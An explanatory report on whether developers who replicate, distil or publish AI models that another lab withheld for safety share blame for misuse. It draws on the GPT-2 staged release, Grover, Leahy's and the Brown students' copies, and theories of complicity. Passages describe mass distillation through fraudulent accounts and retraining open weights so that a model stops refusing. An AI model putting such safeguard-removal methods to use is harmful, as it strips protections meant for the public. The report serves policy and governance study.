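# Responsibility for releasing or selling AI models that another developer withheld for safety

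## What it means to withhold a model, and how others come to have it

Companies and research groups that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes withhold a model from the public, wholly or in part, because they fear people would use it to do harm. OpenAI, an American AI company, did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text, and its competitor Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos. The decision binds only the developer that makes it. Other developers may train a similar model, use the withheld model's answers to copy some of its abilities, or obtain the original, and then publish or sell what they have. Are they responsible for what follows, given that a developer that knew the model better had judged it too dangerous to release?

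In this report, the First lab is the developer that built a model or capability and withheld it for safety reasons. The Later developer is anyone who afterwards reproduces, releases or sells that model or an equivalent. A developer withholds a model when, for safety reasons, it keeps the weights from the public or doesn't let the public use the model at all.

### The parts of a model

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that tells a computer how to use them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific survey initiated by a group of governments, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The developer runs the program on examples, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After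 billions or trillions of examples, the weights contain what the model has learned.

Producing a model takes code, data and computing power. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model on smaller sets of examples and on people's ratings of its answers. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage too. The finished product combines the model with other parts, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful questions and answers.

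A lab can withhold some parts of an AI system and publish the rest. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models for download, groups these parts by what outsiders could do with them: the model itself, material that helps others judge its risks (test results, an account of the training data), and material that helps others rebuild it (training code, settings, a detailed technical paper). Publishing the weights gives everyone a working model, even without the material for rebuilding it. If a lab withholds the weights but publishes all of that material, anyone who can afford the computing can still build the model.

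Scientific custom encourages researchers to share their models so that colleagues can check their results. Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that the best description of a model is the model itself, meaning its code and all its weights. Researchers who share that description therefore also give strangers a working system they can use.

### Degrees of release

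Several arrangements lie between secrecy and a public download, and they differ most in whether the First lab can change its mind.

| Degree of release | What outsiders get | Can the First lab take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No access, and perhaps no knowledge that the model exists | There is nothing to take back |
| A paper only | A description, test results, sometimes sample outputs | No; readers keep what they have learned |
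| Selected partners | Use of the model, or a copy of the weights, for chosen people | Use, yes; copies of the weights, not reliably |
| Monitored service | Answers from a model that runs on the developer's own computers | Yes, but users keep the answers they already have |
| Staged release | Smaller or weaker versions first, larger ones later | The lab can cancel later stages but cannot recall weights already out |
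| Open weights | The weights, for anyone to download | No |

When Solaiman wrote, the public knew about Google's image generator Imagen but could not use it. She warns that the samples a lab chooses to show give little idea of what such a model can do. The monitored service is a form of structured access, in which people use the model without holding its weights. The partner arrangement is too, as long as the partners get no copy of the weights. The operator of a service can record what users ask, limit how much they ask and close their accounts. Software has to do this because the volume is so large. Shevlane notes that by March 2021, customers of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, were generating 4.5 billion words a day with it.

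A developer that publishes a model's weights loses all of that control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) treats access as something that can widen or narrow over time, but treats publishing the weights as irreversible. Bengio and colleagues explain that a hosting site can stop casual users by deleting its copy, but anyone who saved the file can post it again or run it at home. The developer cannot force a correction on people who have the old version. Those people can also retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, which is much easier with the weights than through a service. Restricting downloads to approved researchers helps less than one might expect because, as Solaiman observes, researchers share files with each other.

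A lab that keeps a model closed at first can open it later, but it cannot undo an open release. This also applies to the Later developer, whatever the First lab did.

### How others obtain a withheld capability

Replication means training a new model to match the withheld one, often from its published description. It requires skilled engineers, similar data and enough computing power, and computing power has often been the obstacle. According to Shevlane, OpenAI controlled who could use GPT-2 and GPT-3 only for as long as nobody else had them. That period was longer for GPT-3 because the computing needed to train it cost an estimated $5 million, which few groups could afford. BigScience, a collaboration of over a thousand researchers, set out to replicate GPT-3 on computers that the French government provided, and published the weights of its model, BLOOM. A replica has its own weights, so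 it is similar to the original but not identical. It may be weaker or stronger in the capability that worried the original developer, and only testing can establish which.

A developer can also build a comparable model independently, without a published paper to work from. Competing labs read the same literature and buy the same chips, and they learn from a bare announcement that such a model is possible. It is hard to say how long a First lab remains the only one with the model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that favours releasing weights in tiers according to demonstrated safety, puts the gap at only a few months. Both are estimates of general ability, and a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or slower. They also don't show whether the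 followers caught up by invention or by copying.

Developers who copy a model without its weights usually use distillation. They put many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model on its replies. This can take very little data and money. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples, and a reported cost of about $10,000 to fine-tune one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That sum excludes the cost of pre-training the student, which must be done first.

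How much a student model learns from its teacher varies with the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from seeing the reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions, compared with 11% after training on final answers alone. A much larger student might well have gained more. Still, the result fits the conclusion in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything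 a leading model does. The article carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

The American companies make larger claims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It added that the resulting copies were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation that September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Both companies were accusing competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the records they relied on. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* found no public technical evidence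 for the latest allegations, which concern OpenAI's flagship model.

The only firm requirement for distillation is access to the teacher model's answers. If nobody outside the First lab can query a model, nobody outside can distil it. Distillation therefore matters mainly where a lab has kept the weights but sold access to the model, or has given access to partners whose accounts others might misuse.

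An exact copy of a model requires the original weights file. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Theft seems to be rarer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Anyone with the file can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it. The copy includes the refusals added in post-training, which can be removed, but not any filter that ran on the First lab's own servers.

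Finally, researchers leave and take with them their knowledge of what worked and what failed, much of which never appears in a paper. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and such moves are common in the industry. Departing researchers cannot lawfully take the weights or trade secrets, and they still have to find money, data and chips. Any model they build is a new one, which may be worse or better than the old one.

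### Reproducing, publishing and selling

A Later developer that has the capability by one of these routes can do three things with it. It can reproduce the model privately, for research or its own use. The public still does not have the model, but there is one more organisation whose staff could misuse it and one more place where it could be stolen. It can publish the weights, after which it can no longer control who uses the model or how. Or it can sell use of the model, usually as a service, in which case it can monitor its customers and turn them away, but has a financial reason not to turn away too many.

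Some companies both publish a model's weights and sell a hosted version. The law does not always distinguish between the two. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, a developer places a model on the market whether it offers a download or a paid service. However, an open-source developer that charges money loses its exemption from certain paperwork.

Regulators and scholars also write of "downstream developers", a term that is easy to misapply here. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines one as an actor that modifies another actor's model, for instance by fine-tuning it. The Commission's "downstream provider" is someone who builds another company's model into a system. A developer that trains its own equivalent from scratch does neither, even if it relies heavily on the First lab's paper, so it is the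 upstream developer of a new model. A distiller is harder to classify, because it depends on the teacher's answers but never alters the teacher's weights. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will need to make upstream developers reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting what others may change, but such restrictions on the First lab's model cannot prevent changes to a replica.

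### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose a town has two hardware shops. The first stops selling an industrial drain cleaner because the owner thinks it is too strong for household use, and puts up a notice saying so. The second shop starts selling it. A customer takes a bottle home and leaves it open, and a child is burnt.

The second shop is causally responsible if its sale was part of how the injury came about, which it clearly was. The customer's carelessness and the driver's delivery of the bottles were also causes, and causing an injury doesn't by itself put anyone at fault.

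How much blame the shopkeeper deserves depends on what he knew and what he could have done. He deserves more if he read the notice and ignored it than if he checked the product and concluded, on good grounds, that the first shop was mistaken.

A duty of care is a duty to prevent future harm, and it exists before anyone is hurt. The shopkeeper should keep the bottles behind the counter, explain the danger to buyers and check that the caps close properly. Even if he was blameless when he made the sale, he has more to do now that he has heard about the child.

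The shop is legally liable if a court can punish it or make it pay, which depends on local law. A court might hold the shop liable for a faulty cap that the shopkeeper could not have detected. It might also find the shop not liable because the customer misused the product, even though the neighbours still blame the shopkeeper with good reason.

People who disagree about AI developers' responsibility often mean different things by the word. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of language processing researchers thought professionals should bear ethical responsibility for the misuse of systems they release. Some who said no may have been rejecting blame for other people's crimes, but might accept a duty to take precautions.

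The shopkeeper's blame and duties both depend on what the notice said. If the first shop had dropped the drain cleaner because the profit was too small, he would have learned nothing about burns from its decision. AI labs also withhold things for reasons unrelated to safety. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property, along with misuse, as grounds for withholding the materials needed for replication, and a lab may simply fear being embarrassed by a model that insults people. When the reason is commercial, a Later developer owes the First lab honest dealing, which rules out stealing its files or breaking a contract with it, and owes the public the same care as with any other model. When the reason is safety, the Later developer has a warning from someone who has examined the model, and so has grounds to find out whether its own version has the same danger. It can do this far better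 if the First lab has said exactly what the model did in testing.

The motives are often mixed. In its complaint about distillation, Anthropic warns both of copies without safeguards and of rivals closing a competitive gap. A later developer may reasonably trust such a warning less because the company issuing it profits from it, but would still have to test its own model to learn whether the warning is true.

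## How researchers decided whether to release copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version because it feared misuse. Over the next nine months, students, academics and companies built models of roughly the same size, and each had to decide whether to publish. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from Shevlane's thesis, which draws on 42 interviews he held with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Some of his interviewees appear under pseudonyms, and many had a stake in the dispute they described.

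### Why OpenAI withheld the full model

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and by predicting one word after another it could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on common topics such as Brexit. The model could do badly on highly technical subjects.

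OpenAI worried that people would use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

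Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron told him that the decision was also symbolic, because progress was fast and researchers who did not change their publishing habits while the stakes were low would not be ready to do so when the stakes were high. OpenAI also wanted to discuss the dangers publicly before Google presented similar work. In January a Google team had listed realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a related model, and Cameron expected Google to say little about the risks. OpenAI was therefore claiming tentatively that GPT-2 might be harmful, and more firmly that researchers should get used to holding some things back in the future. Another developer could reject the first claim and still accept the second.

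OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its GPT-2 results. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. In May it published the 355-million-parameter version and described its policy as staged release. The 774-million version followed in August and the full model in November.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The first complaint had some grounds, since on one standard test GPT-2 had lowered the record for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 18.3 to 17.48. Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked that this improvement was what made the model dangerous. Shevlane thinks any lab in OpenAI's position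 would meet the same suspicion, because AI advances in small steps, which makes it hard to say which step creates a new danger, and because a lab that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming credit for a breakthrough.

The magazine The Gradient published both sides of the argument. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* conceded that misuse was a real worry but called withholding the full model unnecessary for safety and harmful to research. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, challenged the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

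### Grover and the argument from defence

Researchers who doubted OpenAI's assessment had little chance to check it. OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger versions to study disinformation, extremist use, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any way to change how the program selected words. The group decided it could not do its research that way and built its own model.

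Between April and late May 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained a model called Grover on news articles, in versions of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Grover was easier to steer than GPT-2 because it wrote an article to match a headline and web address that the user supplied. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Training the largest version took two weeks and cost $25,000, according to the group's paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019).

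Zellers and colleagues argued that keeping such models private would leave the public with little defence against anyone who built one. Their evidence was that a text generator, with some further training, becomes a good detector of generated text. They tested detectors on one article at a time, with half the articles real and half written by the largest Grover, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A detector built from the 355-million-parameter Grover was right 79.5% of the time, against 70.1% for one built from the GPT-2 version of the same size. The detector built from the largest Grover was right 91.6% of the time, so a defender limited to small models would do noticeably worse.

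However, the same detector could also identify articles written by the largest GPT-2, with 96% accuracy, after training only on Grover's articles. This suggests that defenders needed a large model of the right kind, but not necessarily OpenAI's. It does not show that the public also needed the weights. OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. A detector that misjudged 5% of genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 out of every million.

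Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a generator and its detector together should make the world safer, when handing out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would not. Zellers said he wouldn't give everyone a machine gun, but would give them to researchers, who could study how to make better vests. Similarly, he sent the largest Grover to researchers who emailed him, though he vetted them only lightly, by searching for their names on Google. He told Shevlane that he considered the model safe to publish, and had held it back partly because other language researchers disagreed.

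The group also published the smaller generators, all the detectors and the training code. Anyone with enough computing power could use that code to train a full-sized model, and two students soon did. In September, after other large models had become public, the group published the largest Grover.

### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that his copy of the model had taken about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019, and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google provided the rest of the computing through a programme for researchers, which he told Shevlane was worth around $43,000. He had no previous experience with the type of model or chip he used. He said the code OpenAI had published was about 80% of what he needed.

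On 6 June Leahy announced that he would publish the full-sized weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. He told Shevlane that the secrecy had made GPT-2 more attractive to copy, because it was cooler to build something scary. He thought the secrecy might have discouraged established researchers from copying it, because they had reputations to protect.

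Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the plan, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, using examples such as Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy had a higher opinion of OpenAI and was somewhat more worried about the model, but he still intended to release it.

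Leahy changed his mind after a second call, with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, but he worried about how researchers would treat far more powerful systems in future. If they mocked or undercut a lab that delayed a release for safety, the next lab would be under pressure to hurry. He argued that OpenAI's caution was a step towards a better custom, and that Leahy was about to become the famous example of someone who broke it. Leahy told Shevlane that he agreed completely and reversed his position at once.

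The people who knew GPT-2 best failed to convince him that it was dangerous, but Shlegeris persuaded him while granting that it was fairly harmless. Shlegeris was asking him to respect OpenAI's decision even if OpenAI had misjudged this model. That is a stronger demand than avoiding harm, and it depends on a prediction that customs formed over a weak model will carry over to a dangerous one.

Leahy's copy was also much worse than he had believed. He explained in his *Addendum* that he had made mistakes in his tests and shown samples from a half-trained version. He retested the copy with OpenAI's help. On three standard tests, where lower scores are better, it scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67, 109.47 against 8.63, and 202.29 against 36.51. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February.

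Some readers objected that Leahy's restraint was only symbolic, because the copy he withheld was too weak to hurt anyone. He published his decision not to release the copy and its corrected scores on the same day, 13 June (Leahy, 2019), so the dates do not show whether he changed his mind before he knew how weak it was. His restraint was also partial, because he had already published his code and a model slightly larger than the 355-million-parameter GPT-2.

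The objection has force, but Leahy could have gone on to improve his copy. He believed he had found its faults and that they were easy to fix, and he chose not to fix them. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and that another month and more money for data would have brought a much better result. Leahy gave two further reasons for keeping even the weak copy private. Someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, and releasing it would have undermined his message about respecting other people's caution.

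How he handled the decision may be more instructive than the decision itself. He gave more than three weeks' notice, so Shlegeris, OpenAI and others could object before one person's judgement settled the matter for everyone, which is the danger in the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI responded within a day.

### The two releases that ended OpenAI's lead

On 20 August 2019 OpenAI reported that coordination between labs was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI did not name the groups or give the size of their copies, so it is unclear how many had a full-size model. OpenAI added that such conversations were awkward, because they touched on commercial secrets and it was often unclear whom to approach.

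Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students in computer science at Brown University, published the weights of a full-sized copy. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but had not obtained access from OpenAI. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues justified publishing the model on the grounds that other researchers could build on it and that, as the Grover group had argued, large language models were the best tool for detecting generated text. They also made a version of the replaceability argument: since two students with no experience of language modelling had built the model, a great many other people could too, so withholding it would achieve little.

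They reported that their copy had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane places it slightly below the largest GPT-2 but above the second-largest, which OpenAI had published that same week. It was the first model of about GPT-2's full strength that anyone could download.

The students estimated that training the model cost about $50,000 in computing. But Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used about $500,000 worth, all of it donated. They had trained ten models, varying the data and other choices, and the first turned out to be the best. Their post originally gave the larger figure, and a reader asked whether "you can too" meant anyone with a spare $500,000. The students removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. Gokaslan believed someone could train the model for under $10,000 by using cheaper equipment for more than a month.

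One successful run cost about $50,000 for people who already knew what to do. The $500,000 figure is what it cost these two students to work that out, including runs they turned out not to need. Someone starting afresh would have faced a cost between the two.

They adapted the training code that Zellers's group had published for Grover, and kept most of its settings. The group had withheld its largest model from the public in May, but publishing the code made the August release considerably easier.

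Gokaslan and Cohen did not tell OpenAI's policy team about their plan. They had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice but received no reply. The contrast with Leahy is hard to interpret, because he had made a public threat and they had asked a technical question. Still, OpenAI missed an opportunity to discuss release with the first people to publish a copy.

Their most lasting contribution was probably the training data. OpenAI had never released its own, so the students built a substitute, OpenWebText, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* reports that it became the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face's site in early 2023, peaking at about 1.2 million downloads in a month. Facebook used it in building its language model RoBERTa. This is evidence that the project helped research,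 though the students could have published the data without the weights.

Salesforce, a business software company, followed in September with a slightly larger model, CTRL, which had 1.63 billion parameters. In *CTRL* (2019), Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues described it as the largest language model yet released publicly. Critics had found GPT-2 hard to control. CTRL addressed this by letting users specify the kind of text they wanted, including posts in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum.

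Salesforce put more effort into the ethics than the students had. Its researchers arranged an outside review, consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other groups, and provided an email address for discussing the model. They argued that publication would let others check their results and help well-meaning researchers counter misuse. They also argued that scientists could not govern misuse through voluntary moratoriums. They asked users not to promote violence, hate, environmental destruction or human rights abuses with the model, but admitted that this request had no legal force. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had also asked people to use the smaller GPT-2 responsibly, in terms that may have been unenforceable. Like the Brown students, the Salesforce researchers did not contact OpenAI's policy team before publishing.

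### Google's interest in the copies

Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover group and the Salesforce team all trained their models on Google's cloud computers, and Google donated the computing for the two student projects, Leahy's and the one at Brown. Leahy had nearly given up when Google's staff wrote to ask how he was finding the equipment. He told them he was trying to make GPT-2 and would need a far larger cluster of chips, and they offered him one.

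Leahy guessed that somebody at Google found the whole thing funny. Gokaslan had a more commercial explanation. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and competes for customers with NVIDIA, the leading seller of the graphics chips that most developers use to train models. A developer has to adapt a large model's training code to one kind of chip, and later researchers who reuse the code tend to stay with that chip. For a while in 2019, a model of GPT-2's size was much easier to train on Google's chips than on NVIDIA's, so every published copy was advertising for TPUs.

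According to Gokaslan, Google's staff were happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's had drawn too much attention and they did not want newspapers to report that Google was handing out dangerous computing power. Shevlane heard this from Gokaslan and does not report Google's own account. If Gokaslan is right, the company knew about the safety concern and treated it as a matter of publicity.

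These donations complicate the idea that anyone could have made a copy. Many people had the skills, but neither Leahy nor the Brown students paid for the computing. Gokaslan thought they could have found it elsewhere, for instance through a friend whose start-up had spare Google credits. But in both cases, a company with something to sell chose to donate the computing that made the copies possible, so it shares responsibility for them with the people who wrote the code.

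### The labs that held back

Several other labs trained comparable models and withheld the weights, or those of the larger versions. Shevlane collected their reasons from public statements, OpenAI's staff and one interview at Hugging Face.

| Lab | What it built | What it kept back | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A model based on GPT-2, for its chatbot business | Anything larger than OpenAI had published | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed |
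| AI21, an Israeli company | A text generator called HAIM | Versions above 345 million parameters | Respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the risks |
| NVIDIA | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | The weights | Avoiding bad publicity |
| Google | A chatbot, 2.6 billion parameters | The weights | Unresolved problems of safety and bias |
| Microsoft | Turing-NLG, 17 billion parameters | The weights | Concern about the risks of generated text |

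Few of these labs seem to have been convinced that GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 said openly that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. The Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway, so it lost little by waiting. The account of NVIDIA's and Microsoft's reasons comes from Cameron at OpenAI, who had an interest in believing that OpenAI's example had worked. Shevlane could not interview the researchers involved.

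Whatever their motives, these companies were better able than universities to withhold work. They review papers before publication and can tell an employee not to release something. They also employ lawyers and press officers, who worry about consequences that a researcher might ignore. Nobody at Brown had to give the students similar approval, as far as Shevlane's account shows. But companies that restrained their own researchers could also have commercial reasons to encourage other people to publish. Google withheld its own chatbot in January 2020, months after its cloud staff had helped students to copy GPT-2.

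NVIDIA showed particularly little restraint. It withheld the trained Megatron model, which might have embarrassed it, but published the training code. The code was designed to spread the work across many NVIDIA chips, so releasing it helped sell them. Gokaslan thought that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2.

### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The range presumably reflects doubt about which model to count. Zellers was sending out the largest Grover on request after three and a half months, the Brown students published after six, and Salesforce after seven. OpenAI published its own model after nearly nine months, when similar models were already available from others.

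OpenAI's handling of the delay may have shortened it. Zellers's group and the Brown students both built their models after failing to get the access they wanted, and the secrecy attracted Leahy. Giving researchers more access might have removed some of these motives, but it would also have put the weights on more computers, from which they could leak. If OpenAI had published everything in February, nobody would have needed to copy the model, but there would have been no delay.

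OpenAI used the time to look for misuse. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but most seemed to understand little about the technology, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed much of the interest to media coverage of its own announcement. It found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no clear evidence that people were sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

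Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums could not reveal what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The evidence also comes mostly from a period when only the smaller versions were public. It gives some reassurance about those versions, but it can't show what people would have done with the full model if OpenAI had published it in February.

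Tests by OpenAI's partners were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions. In one Cornell University study, 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles. In another Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version.

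OpenAI took the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to publish the full model in November. That reasoning is sound if the 774-million-parameter version is already public, because the full model then adds little. But OpenAI had published the smaller version itself in August. A lab that releases a model in stages and compares each stage only with the previous one may find little difference each time, even if the total change since the first stage is large.

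The other reasons were the lack of strong evidence of misuse, the full model's value for detection research, and a wish to give later developers an example of a completed staged release. OpenAI noted that larger models had appeared since August but said it was keeping to its original plan. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Solaiman and colleagues had also conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, and determined people could replicate the rest.

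In 2023, Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report, noted that staged release had provoked debate but that some people still recommended it. She added that the stages had no standard length and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

Clark, who had tried to persuade Leahy in 2019, reassessed the episode in 2024, when he was working at Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him at length in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark still thought that well-founded predictions about AI risks would come true at some point, but he wrote that people had "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. He saw this as a serious problem when people used such predictions to justify current policy, and he warned that governments seldom give back powers they have acquired. Willison added that training a model of GPT-2's class now cost around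 $20.

His criticism applies to OpenAI's specific fears about GPT-2 more than to the argument that had persuaded Leahy, which did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. But a custom of respecting other labs' warnings is harder to maintain if the early ones look mistaken. Clark stood by one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should monitor more systematically how AI spreads, how it affects society and how capable it is becoming.

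## What makes a later developer responsible, and how responsibility is shared

OpenAI found no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 in 2019, so nobody had to decide whether the students and companies that published similar models would have shared the blame for it. Suppose a fraudster had downloaded one of those models and used it to write thousands of convincing letters, and a pensioner had lost her savings after answering one. The fraudster would be guilty whether or not the developer was also to blame. Philosophers call contributing to another person's wrongdoing "complicity", and they have worked out in some detail when the contributor deserves part of the blame.

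### When a contributor shares the blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set a fairly low threshold for complicity. A person is complicit if she knowingly and voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong, even if she would rather it did not happen. Ignorance is no defence if she ought to have known. The book is mainly about humanitarian work, where an aid agency may find that its supplies also sustain a warlord. A developer that publishes a model is in a similar position, because it means to help most users but can expect a few to abuse the model.

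Lepora and Goodin hold that a contributor's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she was for her own action, how much that action contributed to the wrong, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They call this blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the action but other considerations may outweigh it. The students who published a copy of GPT-2 did not share the purpose of anyone who might use it for fraud, which would have kept their blame low without removing it.

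The developer must also have made a real contribution to the harm, which is often hard to establish. Solaiman notes that it may be difficult to trace a harm to a specific system, and the pensioner's letter would probably not show which model wrote it. The size of the contribution matters too. A fraudster who could have written the same letter himself gained only speed from the model, though speed helps a lot if he is sending thousands of letters.

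In *On complicity and compromise*, a later summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) add that contributions differ in how close they are to the wrong, how reversible they are and how often they occur. For AI models, these measures can conflict. A developer that publishes weights acts once, at some distance from any fraud committed with the model, but can never undo the release. A developer that sells access contributes every time a fraudster sends a request, but it can close the fraudster's account.

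*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by the philosopher, disputes the common assumption that people are not accountable for harms they could not control, because a group can do serious harm while each member truthfully denies having controlled the outcome. A developer that has published its weights can likewise deny controlling the fraudster who uses them. But it had complete control when it decided to publish, and it knew it was giving that control up, so its later lack of control does not excuse it.

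The ability to prevent harm depends partly on resources. A large company can test a model for months and monitor how customers use it. The students at Brown didn't have the staff for that, but they didn't need staff to withhold their model. According to *What is complicity?*, an online summary of Lepora and Goodin's conditions, someone who contributes knowingly but involuntarily is complicit but not to blame. This might apply to a researcher whose government forced her to publish her model. It would not apply to a company that publishes because its competitors are gaining customers, since the company chose how to respond.

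Lepora and Goodin's formula does not include benefit, but the kind of benefit a contributor receives affects how responsible it is. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines someone who supplies a gun for a robbery in return for a quarter of the loot. She gains only if the robbery succeeds, so she has a reason to want it to. A developer that charges every customer the same price earns a little from a customer who commits fraud, but it earns no more if the fraud succeeds. That income is a better reason to make the developer pay for precautions, and perhaps help the victim, than to treat it as a partner in the crime.

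Complicity also requires someone else to do wrong. If the pensioner had asked the model about her medicines and trusted a dangerous answer, she would have done nothing wrong, so the developer would not be complicit. Its responsibility would be direct, like that of a firm that sells a faulty ladder.

### What the first lab's warning changes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it named spam and phishing among the uses it feared, so anyone who copied the model afterwards could hardly claim they had never considered fraud. That doesn't mean they knew the model was dangerous. Criminals can use almost any writing tool, and a list of possible crimes doesn't show how much easier the model makes those crimes to commit.

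A vague or exaggerated warning can still be useful evidence of danger, even from a lab that exaggerates quite often, but not from one that warns about every model. Suppose that three in every thirty new models are dangerous. If the lab warns about all thirty, a warning gives other developers no reason to change their estimate of the danger from one in ten. If it warns about the three dangerous models and nine of the 27 harmless ones, three of its twelve warnings are correct, so a model it warns about has a one in four chance of being dangerous.

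A one-in-four chance that a model is dangerous is a good reason to test it, even though it isn't proof. The warning therefore changes what the later developer ought to find out, even if it conveys little knowledge by itself. If the developer could easily have checked and did not, its ignorance is culpable, and Lepora and Goodin do not accept culpable ignorance as an excuse.

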